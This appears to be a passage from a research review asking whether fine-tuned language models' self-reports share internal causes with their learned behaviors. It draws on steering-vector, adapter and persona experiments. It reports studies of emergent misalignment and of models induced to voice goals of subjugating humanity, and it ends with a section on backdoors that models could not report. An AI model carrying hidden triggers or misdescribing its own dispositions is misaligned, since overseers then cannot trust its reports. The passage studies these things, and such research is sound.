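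The defense is most convincing for traits that people commonly describe. It is much less convincing for a set of arbitrary preferences, because human writing contains no ready-made description for training to strengthen. The defense also makes the two explanations more similar, because an assumption about the speaker that influences both choices and reports is a shared latent as long as the choices depend on it.

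### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each of the three arrangements predicts for six kinds of test. The last column covers strict parallel learning. The cached-knowledge defense weakens some of the predictions in that column.

| Test | Full sharing | Partial sharing | Parallel learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a single vector on choices alone | It shifts the report too | It usually shifts the report, perhaps only slightly | It leaves the report unchanged |
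| Remove one direction from the trained model | Choices and report both revert | Some removals affect both, others only one | Each removal affects only one |
| Vary the dose | Models with equally strong behavior give equal reports | Models with equally strong behavior can give different reports | Report and behavior can change at unrelated rates |
| Reverse the training, using choices alone | The report reverts with the choices | The report reverts at least partly in most cases | The report stays |
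| Train on descriptions instead of behavior | The behavior follows | The behavior follows to some extent | The behavior stays the same |
| Ask about a learned quantity with no common name | An accurate report is possible if the model can put the variable into words | A rough or incomplete report is likely | The report is no better than a guess |

Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single steering vector could reproduce the self-awareness effect. This is limited support for a shared variable, because (3, 3) in the parallel-learning model is also a single vector and carries two unrelated changes. A real vector has thousands of entries and could carry many. The stronger evidence is that training on choices alone can produce such a vector, although the gradient argument already implies some overlap in that case. *Interim research report: mechanisms of awareness*, a forum post on the risk task,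 suggests that there may be no separate "awareness mechanism", because steering affected choices and self-reports at roughly the same layers. That evidence is also weaker than it may seem, since one layer can hold two variables.

**Removing a direction** tests the arrows in the diagrams most directly. If q is a vector of length 1 in that direction, replacing a vector x with x − (x·q)q deletes the part of x that lies along q. Kocielnik and colleagues apply this both to the steering vector before adding it and to the activations as the model runs.

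The two deletion methods give different results when the activations don't start at zero. Suppose they are (1, 2) before training and (4, 5) afterward. In the partial-sharing model, deleting the second number from the added vector gives (4, 2), and the report score returns to its original value of 2. Deleting it from the activations gives (4, 0), and the report score falls to 0. Deleting from the activations also removes something the untrained model was using, so a collapse in both outputs may only mean that the model can no longer answer properly. But this method can detect a shared variable that forms in later layers, after two different vectors have entered the network.

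**Dose** provides the strictest test of full sharing. If B and R both depend on z alone, and B always rises with z, then the strength of the behavior determines z, and z determines the report. Two copies of a model that gamble equally strongly must therefore describe themselves the same way, whatever their training. Under partial sharing, their descriptions can differ. In the toy model, adding (3, 3), (6, 0) or (0, 6) raises the choice score by 6 each time, but the report score rises by 3, 0 or 6. Cases where behavior stays much the same but reports differ widely therefore count against full sharing. Atkinson and colleagues found such a difference between two stages of one training run, and Weckauff and colleagues found one between models trained on different harmful data. A defender of full sharing could reply that training also altered how the model turns z into words, but that would be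 a second change in addition to the change in z.

**Reversal** of a trained behavior helps distinguish the two explanations only if the later training is narrow. In Vaugrante and colleagues' study, harmful models' self-assessments moved back toward normal after realignment, as the shared-latent explanation predicts. But the realignment data could also have repaired the behavior and the self-description separately. A clearer test would be to train a risk-seeking model to stop gambling, using only examples of choices. If it still called itself risk-seeking, that would be strong evidence that its self-description was cached knowledge.

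**Training on descriptions** reverses the usual experiment, which trains a model on choices and tests its self-reports. In the partial-sharing model, training on the report changes only the second number. Adding (0, 3) raises both scores by 3, whereas training on choices raised the choice score by 6 for the same rise in the report. Partial sharing therefore predicts that training on either one affects the other, but not equally. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on the self-reports of misaligned models can pass on the misalignment. However, a self-report is also behavior, so training on hostile text teaches hostility directly. The descriptions need to be neutral in tone for the experiment to test whether reports and choices share a variable.

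**Unnamed quantities** are the hardest case for the cached-knowledge defense. Atkinson and colleagues, adopting a design by Plunkett and colleagues, train models to choose on behalf of fictitious characters, for example to pick a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character has five randomly drawn weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, such as noise or price. A separate prompt asks the model to state the weights. The signs alone can be combined in 32 ways, and a stock phrase such as "prefers cheap products" would give only one of the five signs. An accurate report would be hard to explain unless it drew on what the model had learned for its choices. A poor report would show much less, because the model might have the right variable but be unable to express it in numbers.

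### Why a correlation can't settle the matter

Correlating models' choices with their self-reports cannot tell these explanations apart. Suppose an experimenter trains many copies of a model to different degrees, then measures how strongly each one gambles and how risk-seeking it says it is. In the toy model, three copies that receive (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) have choice scores of 2, 4 and 6 and report scores of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 1 under full sharing, partial sharing and parallel learning, because the training data affects both outputs in all of the diagrams. Testing a thousand copies instead of three would make the correlation more certain but would not help identify its cause.

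*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) includes a general form of this argument. Suppose a model's reports really do depend on a hidden state, and a list gives the probability of every possible report for every prompt. A second system could look up each prompt in the list and draw a report at random with the listed probabilities, without using the hidden state. The two systems would give the same reports equally often, so no amount of questioning could distinguish them. Someone would have to change the hidden state, which would change the first system's reports but not the second's.

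Vaugrante and colleagues therefore go beyond their evidence when they infer that the models maintain internal representations of their own tendencies. Their evidence is that the models' self-assessments rise and fall with harmfulness. That correlation is enough for detecting harmful training, the practical use they have in mind, as long as new cases resemble the tested ones. Morris and Plunkett argue that the cause matters in unfamiliar situations, where cached knowledge may no longer match the model's behavior.

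A correlation is somewhat more informative when the training data stay the same. Suppose an experimenter trains twenty copies on identical gambles and varies only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Under full sharing, a copy that ends up with a higher z should both gamble more and call itself more risk-seeking. If b and r vary independently, the correlation should disappear. But some seeds may make a copy learn everything faster, which would produce a correlation under parallel learning too.

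Some correlations between self-reports and behavior don't come from either kind of learning. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own answers did, which again points to general knowledge about AI systems. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues use separate conversations, which rules out a model just matching its earlier answers. They argue that any correlation that remains more plausibly comes from what training left in the model, but that could be either one variable behind both the self-reports and the behavior or a separate variable for each.

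The lack of a correlation isn't decisive either. If every copy already picks the gamble almost every time, the choices vary too little to show a correlation with anything, even though the copies' self-reports may still vary with the same z that drives their choices.

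## Why would training on behavior alone change what a model says about itself?

Training on choices can change a self-report only if some of the model's weights affect both. This alone does not explain why a language model would have such weights, or why changing them would tend to make its self-report true.

### A concept the model already has

Under the "fuzzy" hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, the overlap exists before fine-tuning begins, because pre-training (the main phase of training) gives the model a representation of risk that many of its circuits (parts of the network that do particular jobs) use. Fine-tuning on gambles would then push the activations toward that representation and change everything that depends on it, including the model's choices and its answers to questions about its attitude to risk.

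Wang and colleagues found some direct support for this. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose safe options and averaged the vectors that the adapter added to the activations. They then computed which tokens this average vector would favor if the model turned it straight into output. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce", but also "clarinet".

The vectors for hidden cities and functions gave no such readable words. For these tasks, the obvious way to build a vector toward London, for example, is to subtract the activations for the code name from those for the real name. Adding this vector works in early layers, but the vectors that training found had very low cosine similarity with it. If fine-tuning does push the model toward its existing concept of London, it does so along a different direction.

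Two studies of emergent misalignment also suggest that the effects of fine-tuning depend on what the model already represents. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks with a normal and a "misaligned" version, and varied the misaligned version's share of pre-training. It then trained models on the misaligned version of one task in one domain and measured how much the behavior spread to other domains, relative to its effect in the trained domain. For a hard task, this ratio rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the misaligned share of pre-training rose from 32.5% to 100%. For an easy task, it stayed near 0.3. Both results fit the idea that narrow training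 spreads through representations built in pre-training, though neither concerns self-reports.

### A fact and its usual implication

An existing concept of risk doesn't fully explain the self-report, because fine-tuning could change the model's behavior without using that concept. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why training might favor the existing connection, although its theory is about facts.

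One experiment used 100 invented people, divided into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared the same fact and implication, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The training data included everyone's fact but the implication for only four people in each group. The experiment tested whether the model could supply the implication for the other 16.

Some pairings were realistic, and others were arbitrary, such as a country of birth with a programming language. The models ranked ten candidates (the five facts and five implications), and the table gives the average position of the right answer, counting from 0. A model that ranked the five languages first, but in random order, would average 2.

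| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, disliked color | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

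All five models handled the real pairs almost perfectly. They also learned most of the arbitrary ones, since 17 of the 20 scores are below 2, though a few are only slightly below. Huang and colleagues chose the learning rate for each model and pairing by its test score, so the table shows the models at their best.

### Why two matrices behave differently from one

To explain these results, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with a single attention layer. Such a layer contains a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O, which affect its output only through their product. Theorists therefore often replace the pair with one combined matrix, which can represent the same functions. Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 subjects in groups of four, giving the implication for one subject per group. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with two matrices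 could supply the missing implications.

The difference comes from gradient descent. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and gradient descent tends toward those that separate right answers from wrong ones with the smallest weights. For a combined matrix, "smallest" means the smallest sum of squared entries. For two matrices, it means the smallest sum of squares over both, and this favors a different product W:

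‖W‖\* = min ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²), over all pairs with W_O W_Vᵀ = W

The quantity on the left is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. These measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along each of its independent directions. If all the rows follow one pattern, only one singular value is above zero, so minimizing the sum favors rows that repeat a few patterns.

A matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, x) shows the effect. The training data fix three entries and leave x open. The squares of the two singular values add up to 3 + x², and their product is |x − 1|, so

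(σ₁ + σ₂)² = 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|

For x below 1 this equals (x − 1)² + 4, and for x above 1 it equals (x + 1)². In both cases it is smallest at x = 1.

| x | Sum of singular values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.25 |

Minimizing the nuclear norm therefore fills in the missing entry with 1, which makes the second row match the first. Minimizing the sum of squares leaves it at 0. In a combined matrix, the missing entry has its own weight, and no training example changes it.

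The theorem also quantifies how strongly the model favors the right implication. Suppose each group has m₁ subjects with known implications and m₂ without, and the training answers beat the wrong ones by a margin of at least 1. With two matrices, the margin on the missing implications is at least the smaller of 1 and √(m₁/m₂). For four known and 16 unknown subjects per group, that lower bound is 0.5. With a combined matrix, the margin on the missing implications is zero.

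### Speakers as rows

For self-reports, each row is a speaker, the first column is a behavior, and the second column is the matching self-description. The first row is a person in the pre-training text who takes gambles and says so. The second row is the AI assistant after it has been fine-tuned to take gambles on data that contain no self-description. Filling in the missing entry makes the assistant call itself risk-seeking. Huang and colleagues don't discuss self-reports, so this reading extends their theory.

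*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) tested a similar setup with artificial agents that solve equations, some truthfully and some not. A model could predict whether an agent would be truthful with an operator it hadn't seen that agent use, but only if the truthful agents in the training data behaved alike. If different agents gave the true answers for different operators, the model had no common pattern to extend. For self-reports, this suggests that the pre-training text must contain many speakers whose descriptions of themselves correlate with their behavior.

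The order of training is different, though. Huang and colleagues trained on facts and implications together, whereas the link between gambling and admitting it comes from pre-training and the assistant's gambling comes later. A small calculation shows what might happen in this case. Give the assistant one number z, the behavior a number p and the self-description a number q, so that the strengths of the behavior and the report are

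B = zp, R = zq

Suppose pre-training has set p and q to 1 and the assistant starts at z = 0. Fine-tuning on choices alone then raises B from 0 to 1. At first, a small change in p has no effect on B because z is 0, so gradient descent changes only z, and R rises as fast as B. Once z is above 0, gradient descent changes p as well. For small steps, p² − z² stays at 1, so when B reaches 1, z is about 0.79 and p is about 1.27. The report R has also risen to about 0.79, although no training example included a report. The increase in p affects only behavior, including that of other speakers the model might imitate.

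In this example, z is a shared latent only because the assistant has a single number. A real network could have a second number that affects only gambling, and changing that number would be parallel learning. The nuclear-norm theorem is a reason to expect training to reuse the common number instead.

It is uncertain how far the theorem applies to real fine-tuning. Its positive result covers one layer with a fixed attention pattern, trained with ordinary gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) compared training methods on recovering a hidden low-rank 40 × 40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it. Gradient descent got the relative error below 0.3, but Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a wide range of learning rates. Adam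 also learned higher-rank attention updates in transformers. Singh also notes that even gradient descent doesn't always find the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

Yet Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their five language models with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the models still supplied most of the missing implications. The effect therefore also occurs outside the theorem's conditions, so the theorem is at best part of the explanation.

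### Associations without a cause

The nuclear norm depends only on the entries of the matrix, so it doesn't matter why two columns agree. The mechanism that connects Paris with French also connects a country with an arbitrary programming language. If the gamblers in the pre-training text usually called themselves careful, q would be negative, and training on gambles would make the assistant call itself careful too. So the report "I am risk-seeking" can be a learned association that happens to be true.

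Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, deliberately created associations of this kind. They generated 1,000 documents about Ducky, a fictional character that explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They trained models on these documents mixed with ordinary web text, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style. The models began encouraging users to let their friendships drift away. Across three such characters and two models, the behavior described only in the documents appeared in 23–93% of responses, and neither stage of training produced it alone.

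Some of the resulting answers are self-reports. Another character, Quanquer, is an alien who studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. After training on documents about Quanquer, models that were fine-tuned only to express an interest in quantum mechanics said their goal was to subjugate humanity. Models fine-tuned to express an interest in chemistry instead said this in only 10% of responses.

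The associations could also form chains. The researchers added documents about a character that discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style then produced whisky recommendations in 64% of responses, although no document described both the style and the recommendations. Minimizing the nuclear norm (the sum of singular values) gives the same result for a matrix with rows (1, 1, ?), (?, 1, 1) and (1, ?, ?), because the norm is smallest when every missing entry is 1.

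These experiments are the closest test of the speaker-and-behavior reading in large models, but they don't show that models form such links as easily from ordinary text, because the documents presented each link as an established fact about a named character. For a third character, which likes owls and acacia trees, the instructions for writing the documents specified that anyone without a preference for owls has no favorite tree.

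An association can still be a shared latent. In the small calculation, R = zq depends on z when the model answers, and resetting z would remove both the gambling and the report. The pre-training text supplies q, which is what speakers with a given disposition usually say about themselves. We should therefore expect self-reports to be least accurate for traits that people misjudge in themselves. Overconfident people seldom call themselves overconfident, so if a model learned overconfidence from examples and correctly reported it, the report would need another source, such as other people's descriptions of overconfident speakers.

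Models without special fine-tuning seem to rely on associations about AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar found that asking such a model about itself, rather than about AI systems, only made its predictions more flattering.

### Training as evidence about a character

Another account of fine-tuning centers on the speaker, which each row of the matrix represents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, start from the fact that predicting stories, speeches and forum posts requires a model to learn how a wide range of people and characters behave. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in conversations with users. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the Assistant in the examples puts security holes in code without being asked, it is more likely to be malicious or sarcastic,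 so the model also gives it other traits of such characters.

The strictest version treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Assistant is initially a cautious character with probability 95% and a risk-taker with probability 5%. The cautious character picks the gamble 40% of the time and the risk-taker 90%. Each training example in which the Assistant picks the gamble multiplies the odds of the risk-taker by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. The probability of the risk-taker is 75% after five examples and over 99% after ten. If risk-takers call themselves risk-seeking 80% of the time and cautious characters 10%, the chance that the Assistant calls itself risk-seeking rises from 13.5% to almost 80% after ten examples, even though none of them contained that description. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it shows how training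 on choices alone could change a self-report.

The best evidence that the implied character matters comes from keeping the trained behavior the same and changing what it implies about the model. Marks and colleagues discuss inoculation prompting, in which the user's message asks for insecure code. The model trains on essentially the same code but doesn't become broadly misaligned, since a helpful assistant would also write insecure code on request. The same test would work for self-reports. If the prompts told the model to pick the riskier option, training on the same gambles should have less effect on how it describes itself.

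Models' internal features also provide evidence. Marks and colleagues describe work on OpenAI's GPT-4o in which fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment strengthened a feature that also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Adding the feature made the misalignment stronger, and subtracting it made the misalignment weaker. Marks and colleagues warn that features reused from pre-training may be easier to find than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

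### Is a character a shared latent?

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes character as a "latent control variable" that fine-tuning sets and that governs behavior across tasks. Su and colleagues trained two models on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance, written in the voice of an evil character, and trained other copies on merely incorrect advice. Training on the evil answers produced much more misalignment and left scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, while training on the incorrect advice lowered them. This is evidence that the evil answers changed the models' disposition rather than spreading mistaken knowledge. It is weaker evidence about self-reports, because the evil answers displayed the character openly and Su and colleagues scored what the models wrote rather than how they described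 themselves.

If one such variable is active both when the model chooses and when it describes itself, the character account is a version of the shared-latent explanation, with the character as z. It conflicts only with the stronger claim that the model arrives at its self-report by examining its own workings.

The character account and Wang and colleagues' hypothesis predict different changes beyond the self-report. A general push toward the concept of risk might also make the model describe the user, or a stranger in a story, as risk-seeking. If fine-tuning changes only the Assistant's character, descriptions of other people should stay roughly the same.

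A character can also be a loose bundle of traits, in which case the account no longer implies a shared latent. If training strengthens only some of the traits, it could produce a misaligned model that denies being misaligned, as Weckauff and colleagues suggest. Bozoukov and colleagues propose that models adopt separate "self-aware personas" in different contexts, because the vectors for risky choices and for insecure code were nearly perpendicular. That result shows the two traits have different variables, but each variable could still produce both the behavior and the self-report for its trait.

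The account is hard to refute because some character fits almost any combination of behavior and self-report. Fiction contains honest gamblers, gamblers in denial and criminals who insist on their innocence. To test the account, an experimenter would have to predict the character before fine-tuning, for instance by showing the original model the training choices and asking how a person who made them would describe themselves. If the fine-tuned model's self-report matched its behavior better than this prediction did, selecting a familiar character would not be enough to explain the self-report.

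## Can one internal change produce both the behavior and the report?

If fine-tuning on gambles does little more than push a model's activations toward a concept it already represents, an experimenter should be able to measure that push and apply it to a model that was not fine-tuned on them. That model should then make the risky choices and describe itself as risk-seeking. The forum post *Interim Research Report* describes such an experiment on Google's Gemma 3 12B, and Wang and colleagues extended the work to hidden cities and functions.

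### From an adapter to a single vector

The researchers trained one copy of the model to pick the risky option in Betley's 288 gambles and another to pick the safe one, holding back a fifth of the gambles for testing. With an adapter on all 48 layers, the copies chose as trained on about 97% of the held-back gambles. A single adapter did equally well on any layer from about 18 to 28. The researchers then asked ten questions about attitudes to risk and recorded how much higher the model scored the risky answer than the safe one. Single adapters on the middle layers changed these self-reports almost as much as adapters on every layer.

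Changing only one layer makes the effect of training easy to isolate. Each layer contains an MLP, which processes each token's activations separately and adds its output to the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. The researchers ran the original model and the safe copy on the same Wikipedia passage about poetry, then subtracted the original's MLP output at layer 22 from the copy's. Of the roughly 90 difference vectors, one per token, all except the first pointed in almost exactly the same direction, although the passage had nothing to do with risk.

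Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a rank-64 adapter, which could have added vectors in 64 independent directions. They compared the vectors it added at 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from a passage about Admiral Nelson. Almost all of the 780 pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter had learned to add a single direction, though the amount could still vary with the text.

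Averaging 20 of the differences gives a steering vector that works without the adapter. The safe copy's vector makes words about caution more likely and "thrilling" and "exhilarating" less likely.

The researchers also trained a vector directly on the gambles, without an adapter, and added it only at the last token before the answer. A vector that only favored one answer letter would have failed, so this one had to change how the model chose between options it had already read. It did better than the layer-22 adapter on the held-back gambles. In Wang and colleagues' tests, trained vectors also matched or beat the adapters on questions about the model's attitude to risk. So on this task, one fixed vector can change both the choices and the self-reports.

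The vector may be so simple only because the training data are so uniform. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. Fine-tuning shifted the activations even on random web text, and the shift revealed what the training was about. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the shift favored tokens such as "stocks" and "investments".

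They suspect overfitting. When all the examples have something in common, a model can improve on them by representing that common element all the time. When they undid the shift, all three models they tested did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two did better on ordinary text. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the shift considerably, and broad training for chat left little or no shift. A model that learned to prefer risk through varied training might therefore store that preference in a more complex form than the Gemma copies did.

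### Do choices and self-reports respond at the same layers?

If the model had a separate mechanism for describing itself, the vector might affect self-reports and choices at different layers. The researchers tested this with four sets of ten questions: held-back gambles, choices between risk and safety in a new format, the self-report questions, and copies of the self-report questions reworded to avoid "you". They added the extracted vector to the residual stream at each of the 48 layers in turn, at 24 strengths, half of them negative to reverse its direction. They compared the largest effects at each layer, leaving out the highest strengths.

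All four sets responded at roughly the same layers. The self-report questions may have responded at slightly later layers than the gambles, but so did the reworded questions and the choices in a new format, so the delay may only reflect the format of the training gambles. The researchers concluded that the model doesn't use one MLP to choose and another to describe itself.

That conclusion is more specific than the test supports. A vector added to the residual stream at layer 20 is normally still there at layer 30, so the test shows by which layer the vector has to be present, but not which layers use it. If layer 32 determined the gamble choices and layer 40 determined the self-reports, a vector added at layer 20 could affect both equally well. Adding the vector at one layer and subtracting it a few layers later would help show whether the choices and the self-reports depend on the same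 layers.

### Self-knowledge or a general push toward risk?

Removing "you" from the questions barely changed the answers. The researchers took this as evidence that self-reports don't depend on any special process for self-description. The vector may make risk seem more attractive, or the word "risk" more probable, whoever the question is about.

But the reworded questions are not a clean control. As a reader of the post pointed out, "which is better, safety or risk?" hardly differs from "which do you prefer, safety or risk?" Both ask for the model's own attitude. A better control would be a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on that attitude, such as whether a cautious character in a story would bet the rent money. The vector would be shifting the concept of risk in general if it changed this answer too, and carrying something more specific if it changed only the model's answers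 about itself.

Experiments with injected concepts suggest that talking about an active concept is much easier than noticing it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments that add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The model only has to read out the vector to name the concept, but it can't detect the injection without recognizing that its internal state doesn't fit the conversation. In Gemma 3 27B, detection and naming depend on largely distinct mechanisms, and naming happens in later layers.

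The questions about risk mostly test the easier ability. Even the prompt for the lottery question includes the fact that the model's developers fine-tuned it, so the model only has to identify the direction of the change. A correct answer is good evidence that the concept of risk is active, but weak evidence that the model can detect that training has changed it.

It is also unclear who "you" refers to in these tests. Chat models normally receive each message inside a chat template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. The researchers left the template out because the model tends to answer that it is a language model and has no personality when the template is present. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that the template alone can change how a model talks about itself, and that steering can reproduce the change. The risk-seeking self-reports may therefore not come from the Assistant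 that users talk to.

### The dispute over what the vector contains

Readers of the forum post disagreed about what the results mean. One thought the results made self-awareness look "structurally latent" rather than trivial. This reader argued that since the vector affects both choices and self-reports, the model's representations of behavior and self-description must already have been aligned before fine-tuning.

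Another reader objected to the conclusion about mechanisms, arguing that fine-tuning changes the model's tendencies and, to a lesser degree, its awareness of them. The vector would capture both changes in those proportions, so adding it would affect both kinds of answer. The reader noted that the vector did move the self-reports less than the gambles, and argued that awareness might still require "something else".

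One of the researchers agreed that the evidence wasn't conclusive, but replied that comparing effect sizes between the sets reveals little because they contain entirely different questions. Comparing which layers have the largest effect within each set is sounder. This answers the point about sizes but not the reader's main objection, that a single vector can still carry two unrelated changes, one for choices and one for self-reports.

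The gradient argument limits this objection for the vector that the researchers trained directly on gambles. Training would never have strengthened a part of the vector that affected only self-reports, so whatever produces the self-reports must also have helped with the gambles at some point during training. It might have helped only slightly, in which case most of the vector would still affect either the gambles or the self-reports, but not both.

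An experimenter could calculate which small change to the vector would most increase risky choices and which would most increase risk-seeking self-reports. If the two changes pointed in the same direction, the vector would be acting on both through a common route. Neither the forum post nor Wang and colleagues' paper includes this comparison, though Kocielnik and colleagues have since built nearly perpendicular vectors for reported and actual risk-taking.

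### One direction for code and codewords

The researcher also conceded that the questions about risk were similar to the training task, and planned to try less similar behaviors. Bozoukov and colleagues tested two such behaviors, writing insecure code and playing Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a codeword. They used Gemma 2 9B for risk, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B for code and Gemma 2 27B for the game. Their smallest adapter had rank 1 and changed a single matrix in a single layer. The table shows the share of answers they classified as self-aware.

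| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One direction extracted from the adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| One vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-1 adapter does as well as the much larger ones on risk and code. It does somewhat worse on the codewords, which Bozoukov and colleagues attribute to the game's greater complexity.

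Extracting a single direction is less surprising here than it was with Wang and colleagues' rank-64 adapter, because a rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of one vector. Replacing the adapter with a constant vector therefore mainly tests whether the amount added has to vary with the prompt. The scores fall by 0.09 for code and by no more than 0.03 for the other tasks, so a constant amount is nearly enough.

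The scores cover only self-reports, so they don't show how well each vector reproduces the trained behavior at the same strength. Without scores for the original models, it is also hard to know how much of the 0.85 for insecure code comes from training, since an original model may sometimes report that its code is vulnerable.

The codewords provide better evidence because some of the questions about them are so unlike the game. But a vector that activates the concept of a ring might make the model mention rings in answer to almost any question, whether or not the vector also represents the goal of getting the user to say "ring". The rule against saying the codeword first is some evidence against this explanation, since training on successful conversations should discourage a vector that merely makes "ring" more probable. A useful control would be to ask the model which word on the list it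 does *not* want the user to say. If it still answered "ring", it would be repeating an active concept rather than reporting a goal.

### When more trainable layers mean less verbal knowledge

Wang and colleagues found that larger adapters could do much worse than single-layer ones on hidden cities and functions. With adapters on all layers, the model almost entirely failed to identify what the code names stood for. With an adapter on a single layer, it could often identify the function 3x + 2, and layer 2 worked best. Single-layer adapters in layers 14 to 16 had some success with Tokyo. Wang and colleagues think single-layer adapters do better because they overfit the training set less.

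The base model, the training data and the questions were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from which layers training could change. When training could change every layer, it may have fit the distances without connecting the code name to the model's concept of Tokyo. When it could change only one layer, the easiest solution may have been to make the code name resemble a concept that later layers could already use. Park's small networks seemed to take a similar shortcut when they learned about invented cities from distances alone.

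Results from single-layer experiments may not generalize to ordinary fine-tuning. Restricting training to one layer, or to one vector, leaves little room for separate changes to the behavior and the report, so the restriction may help create the sharing observed in these experiments. Wang and colleagues also measured the common direction only in single-layer adapters. Adapters on all layers produce similar self-reports about risk, but might do so in a more complicated way.

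However, the restriction doesn't always improve self-reports. In Bozoukov and colleagues' results, the adapters on all layers score highest for both codewords. One possible reason for the difference is that a city's code name must be connected to one particular concept, whereas a disposition such as risk-seeking can take effect by shifting the model the same way on every prompt.

### What the angle between two vectors can show

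Different ways of training toward the same behavior give different vectors. The vector trained directly on safe choices has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the one extracted from the adapter. It is also harder to interpret, since the ten tokens it promotes most include both a Chinese word for "reduce" and "JDBC", the name of a database interface.

The forum post's explanation is that many directions may steer toward safety equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in the activations affects the model's output scores. If a vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv for any steering vector v. Adding v₀ can change the direction of v a great deal without changing the output, like changing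 the unused third number in the toy model. The two Gemma vectors could therefore be quite different and still set the same variable.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of extracting vectors for traits such as politeness and formality. The cosine similarities between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the vectors had similar effects on the text. This may be partly because the steering was weak, since two vectors that point in largely opposite directions should affect the text differently if either has a strong effect.

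Bozoukov and colleagues claim that risk and insecure code have independent representations. They trained copies of the same Qwen model on each task, extracted three kinds of vector from each copy, and found cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. But Wang and colleagues also found low similarities between repeated training runs on a single hidden function, so low similarity alone doesn't show that the two traits are separate.

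Bozoukov and colleagues then deleted the part of each risk vector that lay along a code vector. The share of self-aware answers about risk stayed at 0.92 or above. This adds little, because the deletion removes very little when the vectors are nearly perpendicular. It leaves √(1 − c²) of the vector's length, where c is the cosine similarity, and that is still 96% when c is −0.27. When they deleted the risk directions and asked about code, the scores stayed between 0.82 and 0.87.

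Applying each task's vectors to the other task is more informative than comparing angles, because it measures the vectors' effects. With the risk vectors, 18–22% of the answers about code counted as self-aware, and with the code vectors, 10–11% of the answers about risk did. The original models might score about the same without any steering. The vectors therefore seem to carry information about particular traits rather than a general tendency to describe oneself unfavorably.

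The lack of transfer doesn't rule out a common mechanism for self-description. If part of the risk vector improved self-knowledge in general, adding the vector to a model that writes secure code should make the model say that its code is secure, which would count as a failure to transfer. To detect a general improvement, an experimenter would have to add the risk vector to a model that writes insecure code but doesn't report it.

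### A backdoor that the models could not report

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Betley and colleagues found that models could to some extent report having one. To replicate this, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma models to gamble when a trigger was present and to play safe otherwise. Surprisingly, they could produce this conditional behavior by adding the same vector to every prompt. They report nearly perfect accuracy on new gambles for both adapters and vectors.

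The likely explanation involves attention, the part of each layer that copies information between tokens. At the last token, the model computes a query from the activations h and compares it with a key k for each earlier token. It then copies mostly from tokens whose keys match the query. If W_Q is the matrix that produces the query, adding a vector x to h changes the match to

(W_Q h)·k + (W_Q x)·k

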